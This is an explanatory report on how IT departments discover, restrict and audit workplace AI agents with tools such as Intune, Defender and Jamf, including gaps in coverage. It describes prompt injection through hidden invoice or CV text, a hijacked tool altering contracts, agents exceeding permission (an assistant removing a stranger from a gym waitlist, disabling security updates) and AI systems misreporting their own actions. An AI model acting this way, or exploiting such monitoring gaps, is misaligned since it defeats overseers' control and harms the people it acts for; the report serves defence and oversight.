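# Corporate IT administration as oversight of workplace AI agents

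## What is a workplace AI agent, and what does an IT department control?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, over many steps, towards a goal that a person has set. Office workers use agents to sort email, fill in spreadsheets, write code and book travel. Many of these agents run on company computers or sign in to company accounts, so they fall under the IT department, which sets up employees' machines, decides what software may run on them and investigates when something goes wrong. Software companies designed most of the tools that administrators use for this work before agents were common, and assumed that a person would be at the keyboard.

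A chatbot also contains a language model, but it mostly produces text for someone to read. An agent makes plans and acts on them without continuous human intervention, often towards an objective that its user has only partly specified. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, draws this distinction.

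### One task, step by step

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to enter the week's supplier invoices in the payments spreadsheet and email any supplier whose total doesn't match the order. The agent's program sends the language model this instruction and a list of tools it can use, such as tools for reading files, editing spreadsheets and sending email.

The model only produces text, so it can't open a file itself. Instead, it outputs a request to run the file-reading tool on a particular folder. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the contents of the first invoice to the model. The model then requests a new spreadsheet row, and the software runs that tool and returns the result. The fourth invoice is £200 too high, so the model drafts a message to the supplier and calls the email tool. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished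 or the program reaches a stopping point.

Given an instruction, the model decides what to do, calls a tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next, and the cycle repeats. Microsoft calls the part of the agent that runs this loop the "orchestration layer". The other three components it lists are the model, the tools, and a memory that supplies information the model did not learn in training.

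An agent is awkward to supervise because nobody specifies the order of its steps in advance. Unlike a spreadsheet macro, which repeats the same steps each time, an agent may act differently on two identical prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that this happens because the model's output varies at random and the surrounding material changes. Some agents also start further agents to handle parts of the job. But the model can affect a spreadsheet or a supplier only through a tool call, which is an ordinary software event such as opening a file, starting a program or sending a message to a mail server. Other software can often observe these events and sometimes block them, but it is much harder to observe why the model requested them.

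Some tools come built into the agent. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server can be a local process or a remote service, according to the protocol's documentation.

The same project's Model Context Protocol guide to servers uses the example of booking a holiday. An agent connects to three servers, one for travel, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. The model searches for flights and hotels, checks the forecast, books the trip, adds it to the calendar and sends a confirmation. The agent's program shows the model the tools of all three servers together, so a prompt supplied by the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server. This hardly matters for weather forecasts, but it matters more for an accounts agent connected to a supplier's ordering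 system and the company's email, because text from the supplier could then trigger an action in the company's mailbox. The protocol's designers recommend human oversight and list approval dialogs and activity logs as things an application can provide, but whoever builds the agent decides whether to include them.

### Where the agent runs, and whose account it uses

The clerk's agent could be running in any of four places, and the IT department's view of it differs a great deal between them.

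The agent could be local, meaning it runs on the clerk's computer. Microsoft lists several kinds: command-line programs such as Claude Code, desktop apps such as ChatGPT Desktop, code editors with a built-in agent such as Cursor, and extensions to ordinary editors. All run with the user's permissions, so the agent can generally open whatever the clerk can. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, but the loop and many of the tool calls run on the company's machine.

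A browser agent works inside the web browser as a built-in feature or an extension. It reads pages, clicks, and types in tabs where the clerk has signed in. The accounting website may have no easy way to distinguish those clicks from the clerk's.

The agent could also run in the company's cloud services, on a rented platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The invoices are then in online storage, and the agent can work while the clerk's laptop is off.

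The clerk might instead sign up for an agent on an outside provider's servers, then upload the invoices or connect a work mailbox to it. The loop then runs on computers that the company neither owns nor rents. The IT department can perhaps see the upload, and it can see whatever the agent does in company accounts.

These are the places where the agent's loop runs, but its data may go elsewhere. For example, a local agent may call a remote MCP server and send it invoice files.

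An agent with delegated access uses a person's account and permissions, while an agent with an agent identity has its own account, permissions and log entries. If the clerk can open the payroll files, an agent with full delegated access can open them too, even when its task doesn't require them. With an agent identity, the IT department could limit the agent's access to one folder, one spreadsheet and one mailbox.

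Real systems mix the two. In one arrangement for cloud agents, Microsoft issues a token (a temporary digital pass) that carries both the agent's own identity and the permissions the clerk has delegated to it. A local agent that runs in the clerk's session usually has no identity of its own, which makes its actions harder to tell apart from the clerk's in the logs.

### Three ways for the task to go wrong

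The company might pay £40,000 into the wrong bank account on Friday because someone or something changed a supplier's account number in the spreadsheet. That change could have three different causes, and the edited cell would look the same in each case.

The clerk may have told the agent to do it, which would be employee misuse. Such misuse can be deliberate fraud or carelessness, such as pointing an agent at a folder full of medical claims because that was quicker than picking out the invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch on all the company's devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has write access across the file system and nothing checks whether the person asking belongs to the IT group that may delete logs. The insider couldn't have done this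 damage alone, but someone had given the agent more authority than its user had and let the user direct it.

An outsider may instead have manipulated the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. A supplier's invoice might contain white text on a white background that gives new bank details and tells the agent to use them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

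That title draws a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent it by marking text as data, which the database engine will then never treat as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it processes instructions and documents in the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its user's instructions over anything that looks like an instruction in a document. But David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely, and advises companies to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the agent can use every tool the agent has. This argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed, but it is a sensible basis for deciding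 what an agent may access.

The article also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, which is to edit the payments spreadsheet after reading a supplier's invoice. The supplier has no right to edit that spreadsheet, so an agent reading the invoice shouldn't have it either. A company could split the work between one component that reads invoices and can only output numbers, and another that writes the numbers and never sees an invoice. That would considerably limit what a malicious invoice could do, but the first component could still output a wrong account number.

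Outsiders can also gain access through an agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario similar to the clerk's, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action.

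The last possibility is that nobody meant harm and the agent chose badly. Perhaps it found two suppliers with similar names and "corrected" one record to match the other. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible that turns off security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the agent meets its goal as literally stated, but in a way its user would have rejected.

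The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, described a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym's rules permitted. It also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. Only a place in a gym class was at stake, but the agent had found a way to change a stranger's booking in somebody else's system. A company would want to know that its invoice agent couldn't do something similar.

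Each cause calls for a different response. Disciplining the clerk won't protect the agent from a poisoned invoice, and even a perfect filter for poisoned invoices won't stop the agent from confusing two suppliers. Tightly limiting what the agent can change would help in all three cases.

### What the administrator already has

The standard tools divide fairly well by what their makers built them to govern: devices, programs, data or people.

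Device management software, such as Microsoft Intune or, for Apple hardware, Jamf, sends settings and apps to a company's computers and phones and checks their state. Once a machine is enrolled, it is a managed device, and administrators can configure it, update its apps or wipe it if it goes missing. According to Microsoft, Intune can manage only the work apps and their data on an employee's own phone.

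Group Policy is Microsoft's older system for enforcing settings on Windows computers that belong to a company's domain, its central directory of machines and accounts. According to Microsoft's *Group Policy overview*, a computer applies computer settings when it starts and user settings when someone signs in, and it refreshes both periodically in the background.

Endpoint security software governs the programs on a device. It monitors processes, files and connections, and can block those that look dangerous. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, for example, continuously records running processes, network activity, logins and file changes, and keeps the record for six months so analysts can trace an attack back to its start.

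Data loss prevention, or DLP, is software that recognises sensitive data and blocks or reports its movement. It searches for keywords and number patterns, and it can act on a sensitivity label, a mark such as "Confidential" on a file or email. One of Microsoft's sample conditions is an email to an outside recipient that contains 95 social security numbers. The software can show a pop-up warning, block the action but let the employee override the block by giving a reason, or block it with no override. The first two responses rely on a person who sees the message and might reconsider.

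Sign-in rules control how people get access to company systems. *What is Conditional Access?* describes Microsoft's version, Conditional Access, as a set of if-then statements. For example, if a user wants to open the accounts system, then the user must pass a second identity check or be on a managed device that meets the company's standards. The rules can also depend on location and on signs that an account is at risk. As of March 2026, administrators could also apply them to agents, though Microsoft still labelled that option a preview.

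Audit logs are also mainly about people. An audit log records who or what did which action, and when. Microsoft says its system creates a record when "a user or admin" performs an audited activity, and how long the record is kept depends on the company's licence.

The invoice agent is a program on a device, it handles data, and it acts with a person's permissions, so each of these tools gives the IT department some control over it. Microsoft, which sells most of them, advises companies to "manage agents the way you manage people". But the tools may not check the right thing. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that companies built their security around boundaries, and that the tools check whether a user may open a file or whether data may leave the company. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each pass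 such a check. The clerk may both read confidential price lists and email suppliers. If the agent reads the price lists and then emails a summary to a supplier, the rules allow both actions, and a rule that judges each request by itself does not connect them. DLP might still catch the email if the summary contained a pattern it recognised, but in Tallam's view it could not determine whether anyone had authorised the plan behind the email.

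Tallam argues for a new layer of control that would judge an agent's plan as a whole, and has tested the core of it but not a full system with live agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that companies should secure them within the frameworks they already have. The two positions overlap, since Tallam would still use the existing network, identity, device and data controls to carry out decisions, and the agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. It remains unclear how much the existing tools can do without a new layer, and that depends on what a company needs from them.

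### Find, limit, stop, reconstruct

Overseeing an agent involves four tasks, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for another.

*Finding* an agent means knowing that it exists. If the clerk installed it last week without telling anyone, any policy about agents will affect it only by luck. Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, organisations should keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it. Keeping the registry is clerical work, but the comparison is harder because it requires an independent way to see which agents are running.

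To *limit* an agent is to restrict what it can do before it starts. The invoice agent might be allowed to read one folder, write to one spreadsheet, and email only addresses on the supplier list. Security specialists call this least privilege. The agencies add that systems should check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was right when granted but hasn't been reviewed since.

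To *stop* an agent is to halt a harmful act in the short time between the model's request for a tool and the tool's effect. The clerk can restore a spreadsheet cell on Monday, but can't retrieve an email full of confidential prices from the supplier's inbox. An alert that arrives an hour later may be valuable, but it doesn't stop the act. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring and mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents among the controls that organisations may need. The joint guidance also calls for a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to undo, and for the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. The guidance acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A company therefore can't have a person approve every step and still get much use out of the agent.

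To *reconstruct* an event is to establish afterwards what happened. For the £40,000 payment, that means working out which of the three causes was responsible. A record that the cell changed at 14:07 under the clerk's account fits all three, so an investigator also needs the clerk's instruction, the text of the invoice as the agent received it, and the sequence of tool calls. Asking the agent is not enough, because some AI systems have given false information about their own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend checking agents' reports against system logs and preventing agents from writing to those logs. They also warn that the logs grow very large and contain much repetition, so finding the relevant invoice can take a long time even when the record is complete.

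## Can administrators find the agents on company devices?

On a managed device, administrators can usually find the popular agents if the company pays for the right software. They are much less likely to find a brand-new agent or one that an employee wrote. An agent can leave an installation record, a running process, and network traffic to the service that hosts its model. Most discovery tools rely mainly on one of these traces, so what they find depends on how the agent reached the computer as well as what it does there.

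Suppose an analyst in the accounts department has four agents on a Windows laptop. The first is ChatGPT Desktop, from the Microsoft Store. The second is Claude Code, a command-line agent that the analyst installed from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The third is Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code. The fourth is a Python script that the analyst wrote. It sends each new invoice to a language model over the internet, then renames, moves or edits files according to the model's output.

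### The list of installed apps

The app inventory feature in Intune, Microsoft's device management software, finds apps through two sources, according to Microsoft's documentation. It reads the "uninstall keys" in the Windows registry, which are entries that an ordinary installer writes so that Windows can remove the program later. It also reads Windows' list of Store apps. It records each app's name, version and publisher, and whether the app belongs to the whole device or to one user. If it belongs to one user, the record includes that person's company ID. Administrators can choose to collect more, such as the install folder, date and size.

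ChatGPT Desktop appears in the inventory because it is a Store app. Claude Code doesn't, because npm copies a package's files into a folder and leaves no uninstall key. The inventory may well list Node.js, the program that runs npm packages, but people have Node.js for many reasons unrelated to AI. The inventory lists VS Code but not its Cline extension. For the script, an administrator could learn at most that the laptop has Python on it.

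The inventory lists apps that employees chose alongside those that the IT department sent out. Microsoft says it covers apps "regardless of how they were installed", but that is true only of software in the two places the inventory reads, and three of the analyst's four agents are in neither. For the fourth, ChatGPT Desktop, the inventory doesn't show whether anybody has opened the app or which MCP servers it can use.

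App inventory also collects nothing until an administrator creates a policy, selects the properties to collect, and assigns the policy to a group of devices or users. The devices must be enrolled in Intune and joined to Microsoft Entra, the company's cloud directory of accounts and devices. After that, active devices report several times a day.

Intune's older feature, Discovered apps, needs no policy and also covers Macs and phones. It refreshes more slowly, in many cases once a week, and records less about each app. Microsoft intends to replace it with app inventory eventually, but for now both are available, and app inventory works only on Windows.

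### Running processes

Endpoint security software already monitors the programs that run on a device, including npm packages and editor extensions, but until recently it could not label a process as an agent. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) announced a preview of agent discovery in Microsoft Defender on 2 June, and explained that local agents "run as ordinary processes" with little of the context that security staff need. The new feature recognises the processes of known agents and lists each agent separately in an inventory.

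The full release came on 29 October. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) says that Defender discovers supported agents "by observing their activity", so the missing uninstall key doesn't prevent discovery. On the analyst's laptop, Defender should list ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Code and Cline, all of which Microsoft names as supported.

Each entry gives the agent's name, version, vendor, related process, device and user account, along with a history of when Defender detected it. Microsoft's documentation for the June preview also mentions auto-approve status, which shows whether the agent may run its tools without asking the user each time. This helps administrators decide which agents to look at first. If Claude Code on the analyst's laptop asks before running a command, the analyst has at least a chance to notice a bad one.

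Defender also lists the MCP servers that each agent is set up to use. Depending on the configuration, an administrator can see a server's name and type, and either its network address or the command that starts it on the laptop. An entry for an email MCP server would show that the analyst had given Claude Code a way to send email, but not whether Claude Code had sent any.

Defender's inventory counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so the total may be far higher or lower than the number of agents running at any given moment. In Microsoft's example, one person running Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same machine produces a single entry. If two people use Claude Code on that machine, there are two entries.

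Defender can also map what an agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT Desktop agent has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits those of an Amazon cloud account, through which it could reach stored files, encryption keys and servers. Defender builds the map from permissions, so it shows possible damage rather than what the agent has done. One of Microsoft's published sample queries matches each agent with every account that has credentials on the same device, so on a shared computer the results could include people who have never used the agent.

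Administrators can save a query like this as a rule. Defender would then raise an alert when, say, a new agent with auto-approve switched on appears on the laptop of someone with access to production systems. For a large company, these alerts are probably more useful than the inventory, since few people will read a list of several thousand agents every week.

Discovery starts automatically and needs no extra software, but it works only on devices that meet the conditions. In the June preview, the company had to have connected the device to Defender for Endpoint, and Microsoft's antivirus had to be running in active mode, as the device's main antivirus. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an assessment for the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, Miller (2026) pointed out that customers who rely on another company's endpoint detection software couldn't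 use the feature.

Jamf does something similar on Macs. Its AI Visibility dashboard, described in *AI Governance*, has a card for each AI product it has detected. The card shows the product's name, the identifiers of its main app and helper processes, and the number of events over a chosen period. That count would help an administrator distinguish an agent that somebody tried once from one that runs all day.

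LiveNews.co.nz's *Jamf launches AI Governance* (2026), a reprint of Jamf's July press release, says the data covers command-line tools and background agents and comes from monitoring software that Jamf customers already have. At launch, Jamf's settings for controlling agents covered only Claude Code, Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex, so a customer could see more agents than it could configure.

Jamf argues that rival approaches each give only partial information about an agent. Its *AI governance for Mac* says endpoint security software shows that a process is running but not which model it uses, which files it may open or which MCP servers it can reach. Defender now lists MCP servers, but the other criticisms may still apply to it, since the details Microsoft says it records for a local agent include neither the model nor the folders the agent may open.

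### Network traffic

Most agents send a request to a model on somebody else's servers before every step, so they produce a steady stream of connections. A monitoring service between the company's devices and the internet can record which device or user connected to which address, and when. With a list of the addresses that AI providers use, the company can identify the devices that contact them.

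The network record is the only one of the three signals that gives an administrator a straightforward hint about the Python script, which has no installer or vendor but has to contact a model. Administrators can't easily tell from the record whether an agent made the connection. A connection to an AI company could come from a chatbot in a browser tab, from Claude Code, or from a script that translates product descriptions without accessing any files. Traffic to these services is normally encrypted, so without further inspection the record contains the address but not the request.

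Some agent activity never reaches the network. A local MCP server runs on the same laptop as the agent, and a person can also run a small language model there with a program such as Ollama. A remote MCP server does produce traffic, but its address may look like that of any other web service. Jamf says that network tools can detect connections to AI services but not what the agent does on the device.

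Microsoft is adding network-level agent discovery through Global Secure Access, its service for routing and filtering employees' internet traffic. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a guide for small IT teams, lists the feature as still in preview in late November.

### Which tool sees which agent

The table applies each method to the analyst's laptop. For Jamf, the table assumes the same four agents are on a Mac, with the desktop app downloaded from its maker's website. The entries are inferred from the toolmakers' descriptions of how their tools work, not from a test.

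| Agent | Intune app inventory | Defender agent discovery | Network monitoring | Jamf AI Visibility (Mac) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Desktop, from the Store | Yes, as an installed app | Yes, with user, device and any MCP servers it detects | Connections to OpenAI | Yes, as a product |
| Claude Code, from npm | No; perhaps Node.js | Yes, with the same details | Connections to the model's host | Yes, as a product |
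| Cline, in VS Code | No; only VS Code | Yes, with the same details | Connections to the model's host | The editor; possibly not the extension by name |
| Home-made Python script | No; perhaps Python | Not as an agent; its process may be in the general records | Connections to the model's host | Probably not as an AI product |

Defender's ordinary records may still reveal the script, because they include processes and connections whether or not Defender recognises them as part of an agent. They may show, for example, that Python started at 9:02 and contacted a model provider every few seconds all morning. pisinger similarly says in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* that assistants outside Microsoft's list for real-time protection may still show up in normal endpoint data. But an administrator has to think of searching for that pattern and then work out what the script does. The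 agent inventory is supposed to save administrators this work, but it doesn't do so for home-made agents.

### Why a list of supported agents leaves some out

Microsoft's coverage grew quickly in 2026. In May, the company launched Agent 365, its product for managing agents, and said that people were already installing Claude Code and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw on their devices (Microsoft, 2026). At first, it offered discovery of local agents only for OpenClaw, and only to customers in an early-access programme called Frontier, according to the launch text reprinted in WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations*. A month later, the Defender preview covered more than 20 types of agent, and the October release covered more than 50 "supported agents and MCP servers".

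Microsoft put the figure at more than 60 local agents at its Ignite conference on 17 November, according to the company announcement quoted by Digital Matters. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarising a report in the trade publication Dark Reading, gives 60 types on Windows and says Microsoft expected to reach 65.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Microsoft's wording in October leaves it unclear whether the 50 includes MCP servers. The November figure combines Defender with Global Secure Access, whose discovery feature is the one still in preview. The list clearly got much longer, but the figures don't give a precise growth rate.

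A list like this can only contain agents that Microsoft has already studied. Defender needs a distinctive feature to tell Claude Code from other JavaScript processes, and it needs the location of the agent's settings to report its MCP servers. Someone has to work out these details for each product and check them again when the product changes. Microsoft's examples in October include Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Perplexity's desktop app, but neither appears in its published list from the June preview. If a developer installed Kiro in July and used it every day, the inventory may well have left it out for months.

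Home-made agents are harder to find because they will probably never be on the list. Each one may exist on a single laptop, under whatever file name its author chose, and share its process name with every other Python program. They have also become easy to write, since a coding agent can produce the necessary loop on request.

How much this matters depends on which agents people use. Miller called the June list "currently quite short", but thought it included the tools that most organisations would want to find. If nearly everyone in a company uses one of five well-known products, a list of 60 covers nearly everyone. Unlisted agents such as the analyst's script are still a concern, because nobody has reviewed the script and it has the analyst's access to the invoices.

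An inventory may therefore be blank because the laptop has no agents, because it has an unsupported one, or because it doesn't meet Defender's conditions. An administrator can check for laptops that don't meet the conditions by comparing the devices that report to Defender with the company's full list of computers. Personal laptops and agents on an outside provider's servers won't be on either list.

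### Agents that somebody has registered

A company can also keep a registry of agents that their owners or platforms declare, as Agent 365 does. An administrator connects a supported platform once, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or Amazon's Bedrock, and Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into the registry without any change to their code. Each entry records what the agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms the administrator can also see what people asked the agent to do and whether it succeeded.

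Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents between May and the Ignite conference. This is a vendor's count of registry entries, and it doesn't measure how many of those agents are in use or how many others companies have failed to find. The analyst's script, for example, would be included only if somebody had registered it.

The registry is still useful for finding local agents, because the administrator can compare it with the agents discovered on devices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this comparison. If Defender finds Claude Code on 80 laptops and the company has approved it for 50 people, the administrator needs to talk to at least 30 people or write a device policy.

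However, the two lists aren't fully merged. Microsoft's Defender portal shows cloud agents and local agents on one page but under separate tabs, according to Microsoft's preview documentation. The underlying data is also in separate tables, so a query for registered agents won't return the ones Defender found on laptops. Microsoft is working on showing unapproved local agents in the Agent 365 registry too, but that feature was still in preview in November.

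### Licences, prices and small organisations

Whether a company can use any of this depends heavily on its subscriptions. Microsoft sells its main packages for large organisations as Microsoft 365 E3, E5 and E7, with more security features in the higher tiers. The table combines findings from Digital Matters' November review of Microsoft's licensing pages with the makers' documentation.

| Feature | What the company needs |
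|---|---|
| Intune app inventory | Windows 10 or 11 devices enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra, plus a collection policy |
| Defender's list of local agents and their MCP servers | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, which E5 and E7 include, on connected devices |
| Defender's risk levels and recommendations for those agents | E7, or Agent 365 together with Plan 2 |
| Local agents page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre (preview) | E3, Intune and membership of the Frontier programme |
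| Jamf AI Visibility | Jamf for Mac |

Microsoft launched Agent 365 at $15 per user per month. A company can get the basic list of local agents without it, but needs either Agent 365 or E7 for the risk ratings. It may also need Agent 365 for agents in the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Transition agent security to Agent 365*, Defender has required an eligible Agent 365 licence since 1 July 2026 to discover agents built with Copilot Studio. Customers previously got this through a different Defender product. Licensing everyone at a 40-person firm at the launch price would cost $7,200 a year, on top of whatever the firm pays for Defender.

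Many small firms have none of the packages in the table. They buy Microsoft 365 Business Premium, which includes Defender for Business, a product with only some of the Plan 2 features. Digital Matters found no statement from Microsoft on whether agent discovery works there, and advises readers to assume it doesn't until they have checked their own portal. These firms can get discovery by paying for an add-on called the Defender Suite, which includes Plan 2.

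Without it, a small firm that uses Intune can still switch on app inventory, which would have found one of the analyst's four agents. In a company of twelve people, someone could also spend a morning asking each person what AI they use. This might turn up the Python script, which none of the tools would have labelled as an agent, but it depends on people answering candidly and on somebody asking again in a few months.

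## Can device policies limit what an agent may do?

Device policies can limit what an agent does, but so far the most precise limits work with very few agents. An administrator can block an agent's program, deny company access to any computer that has it installed, change the agent's settings, or run it in a container that restricts which files and network connections it can use. Blocking is the crudest method because it prevents the agent's useful work as well as the risk. A container can let an agent edit one folder and keep it out of another, but only if the agent's maker has built it to use containers.

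None of Microsoft's new agent policies covers all four agents on the analyst's laptop: ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Code, the Cline extension and the home-made Python script.

### Blocking the program

Microsoft's admin centre has a Shadow AI page, still in preview, for finding and blocking agents that a company hasn't approved. In May 2026, Microsoft listed only OpenClaw. By 25 August, the page could detect seven agents but could still block only OpenClaw.

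A separate preview page covers local developer tools. Nair (2026) published the page's list on 24 November in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre*. The list has 23 agents, not the 40 in the title, and Microsoft can block seven of them.

| Page and date | Agents it can detect | Agents it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow AI, May 2026 | OpenClaw | OpenClaw |
| Shadow AI, August 2026 | OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Ollama Desktop, Poe Desktop, OpenCode, Claw/ZeroClaw | OpenClaw |
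| Local Agents, November 2026 | 23, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot CLI, Kiro and Windsurf | Gemini CLI, and the VS Code extensions for Claude Code, Cline, Codex, Gemini Code Assist, GitHub Copilot and Roo Code |

Six of the seven blockable agents on the November list are VS Code extensions, probably because VS Code already lets administrators decide which extensions it will run, so Microsoft didn't have to build a separate block for each one. As a result, Microsoft can block Claude Code as an extension but only detect it as a command-line program. On the analyst's laptop, the administrator could block Cline but not Claude Code. In August, Microsoft could detect ChatGPT Desktop but not block it, and the script is on neither page.

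Blocking an agent that has no ordinary installer can also affect other software. Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline*, a set of recommended Intune settings for blocking OpenClaw, restricts Node.js and Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. OpenClaw commonly relies on both. Firewall rules also limit the connections that Node.js can make. Microsoft warns that the settings "might not fully block all agent execution paths".

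HTMD Blog's *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* points out that plenty of software unrelated to agents uses Node.js. The baseline might therefore stop the tool a web developer uses to build the company's website from downloading what it needs. It could make sense for the accounts department, where few people need Node.js, but it would be a poor choice for the software team.

A block also takes time to reach devices. In *Shadow AI (Frontier)*, mbcloudteck estimates that the OpenClaw policy could take as little as 15 minutes but might take up to eight hours. That is fast enough to enforce rules about which software employees may use, but far too slow to interrupt an agent that is already deleting files.

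Windows has a more general tool, App Control for Business, which can block any program the company hasn't approved. It works even against unfamiliar agents, because the administrator lists permitted programs rather than forbidden ones. But somebody has to approve every program that employees need. It would also do little about the analyst's script if the accounts department uses Python for other work, because the approval applies to Python and the script is only a file that Python reads.

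### Refusing company access to the device

Intune already checks whether a computer meets the company's standards, such as having an encrypted disk and a recent version of Windows. Its software compliance policy adds a list of forbidden apps to those checks. Microsoft announced the policy on 17 November, and KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* still described it as a public preview on 5 December.

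Microsoft's November 2026 article *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* explains how it works. To forbid ChatGPT Desktop, for example, the administrator finds the app in Intune's app inventory and copies its identifier, which is the "package full name" for a Store app or the installer's product code for an ordinary Windows program. The administrator then enters the identifier in a software compliance policy and assigns the policy to the accounts department.

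The company also needs a Conditional Access rule that lets only compliant devices reach email, shared files and other company systems. When Intune detects ChatGPT Desktop on the analyst's laptop, it marks the laptop noncompliant, and Conditional Access blocks it from those systems. The administrator can write a message telling the analyst which app to remove. After removing it, the analyst can request an immediate check, and access returns when Intune confirms that the laptop is compliant.

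In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a review of the announcements, independent Intune specialist Burgerhout (2026) likes this design because companies already use the same chain for encryption and Windows versions, but notes that Microsoft's summary didn't define an agent. The guide partly answers this. The preview looks for app identifiers and doesn't recognise agents themselves, so the administrator has to know which apps contain them.

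The preview can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone executables (programs that run without an installer). This rules out Cline, Claude Code and the script, so the policy can target only one of the four, ChatGPT Desktop. The administrator could forbid VS Code to get rid of Cline, but then everyone in the group who uses VS Code would lose access to company systems. Some agents also come in several apps, and each app needs its own entry.

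An update may also stop a policy entry from matching, because a Store app's package full name normally includes its version number. An administrator should therefore test an entry for ChatGPT Desktop again after the app updates itself.

Microsoft says that Conditional Access can block the whole device from company resources "even while the agent is inactive". An analyst who tried ChatGPT Desktop once in September and forgot about it could lose access to email and the payments spreadsheet on the last day of the quarter. This may be acceptable when the company considers the agent dangerous, but if the agent merely lacks approval, a week's warning would do less damage. The administrator should at least find out how many laptops have the app before turning on the policy.

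The policy is strict, but it doesn't stop the agent. ChatGPT Desktop can still run on a noncompliant laptop and work with files already there. Nair (2026) also points out in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that an agent with its own access might retrieve information from a mailbox even though Conditional Access had refused the user's device.

On phones, Intune's app protection policies are a less restrictive option. They apply to work data inside a particular app and can work on phones that the employee hasn't enrolled with the company. An administrator can require a PIN, restrict copying and pasting, and prevent people from saving work files to personal storage. The app's maker has to build in support, and Microsoft says the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot have done so. An employee could then keep the ChatGPT app without the company cutting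 off the whole phone.

### Settings, and what enforces them

An administrator can often let people use an agent within limits by changing its settings. How much protection a setting gives depends on which software enforces it.

Windows enforces some settings itself. Administrators can set Microsoft's Windows AI policies through Group Policy or device management software such as Intune. Several of these policies concern "agent connectors", which "are just MCP servers" (Microsoft, *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers*, 2025). Windows keeps a registry of connectors. Microsoft supplies one for system settings and one for File Explorer, which an agent can use to find and organise the user's files.

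Windows policies let an administrator force all agent connectors, or only remote ones, on or off. Other policies set a minimum level of restriction for connectors or disable agent workspaces, which are separate Windows sessions where an agent can work alongside the user. Microsoft's April 2026 documentation listed "User in control" as the default for all of these policies, so employees decide unless their company changes the settings. At that time, the policies worked only in Insider Preview builds, Microsoft's test versions of Windows, and did not cover the Pro edition that many small firms buy.

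These policies appear to govern only connectors that go through Windows. Claude Code has its own list of MCP servers and can start them itself, so switching off Windows connectors probably wouldn't disconnect an email server that the analyst had added to Claude Code.

A policy can also do less than its name suggests. Microsoft's RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp policy, which has been released for ordinary versions of Windows, uninstalls the Copilot app only if the computer also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user didn't install the app, and nobody has opened it in the past 28 days. Users can reinstall the app afterward.

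macOS controls whether an app may open folders such as Documents or operate other apps. A company can send out a configuration profile that denies these permissions to a named app. This works fairly well for a desktop agent, but a command-line agent usually shares the permissions of the terminal app that started it, so denying them to the terminal would also affect everything else the employee does there.

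Agent makers provide their own settings for companies, which the agent's program normally enforces. Anthropic lets administrators install a managed settings file for Claude Code that takes priority over the user's settings. The file can forbid particular commands or access to particular files, and disable the mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts.

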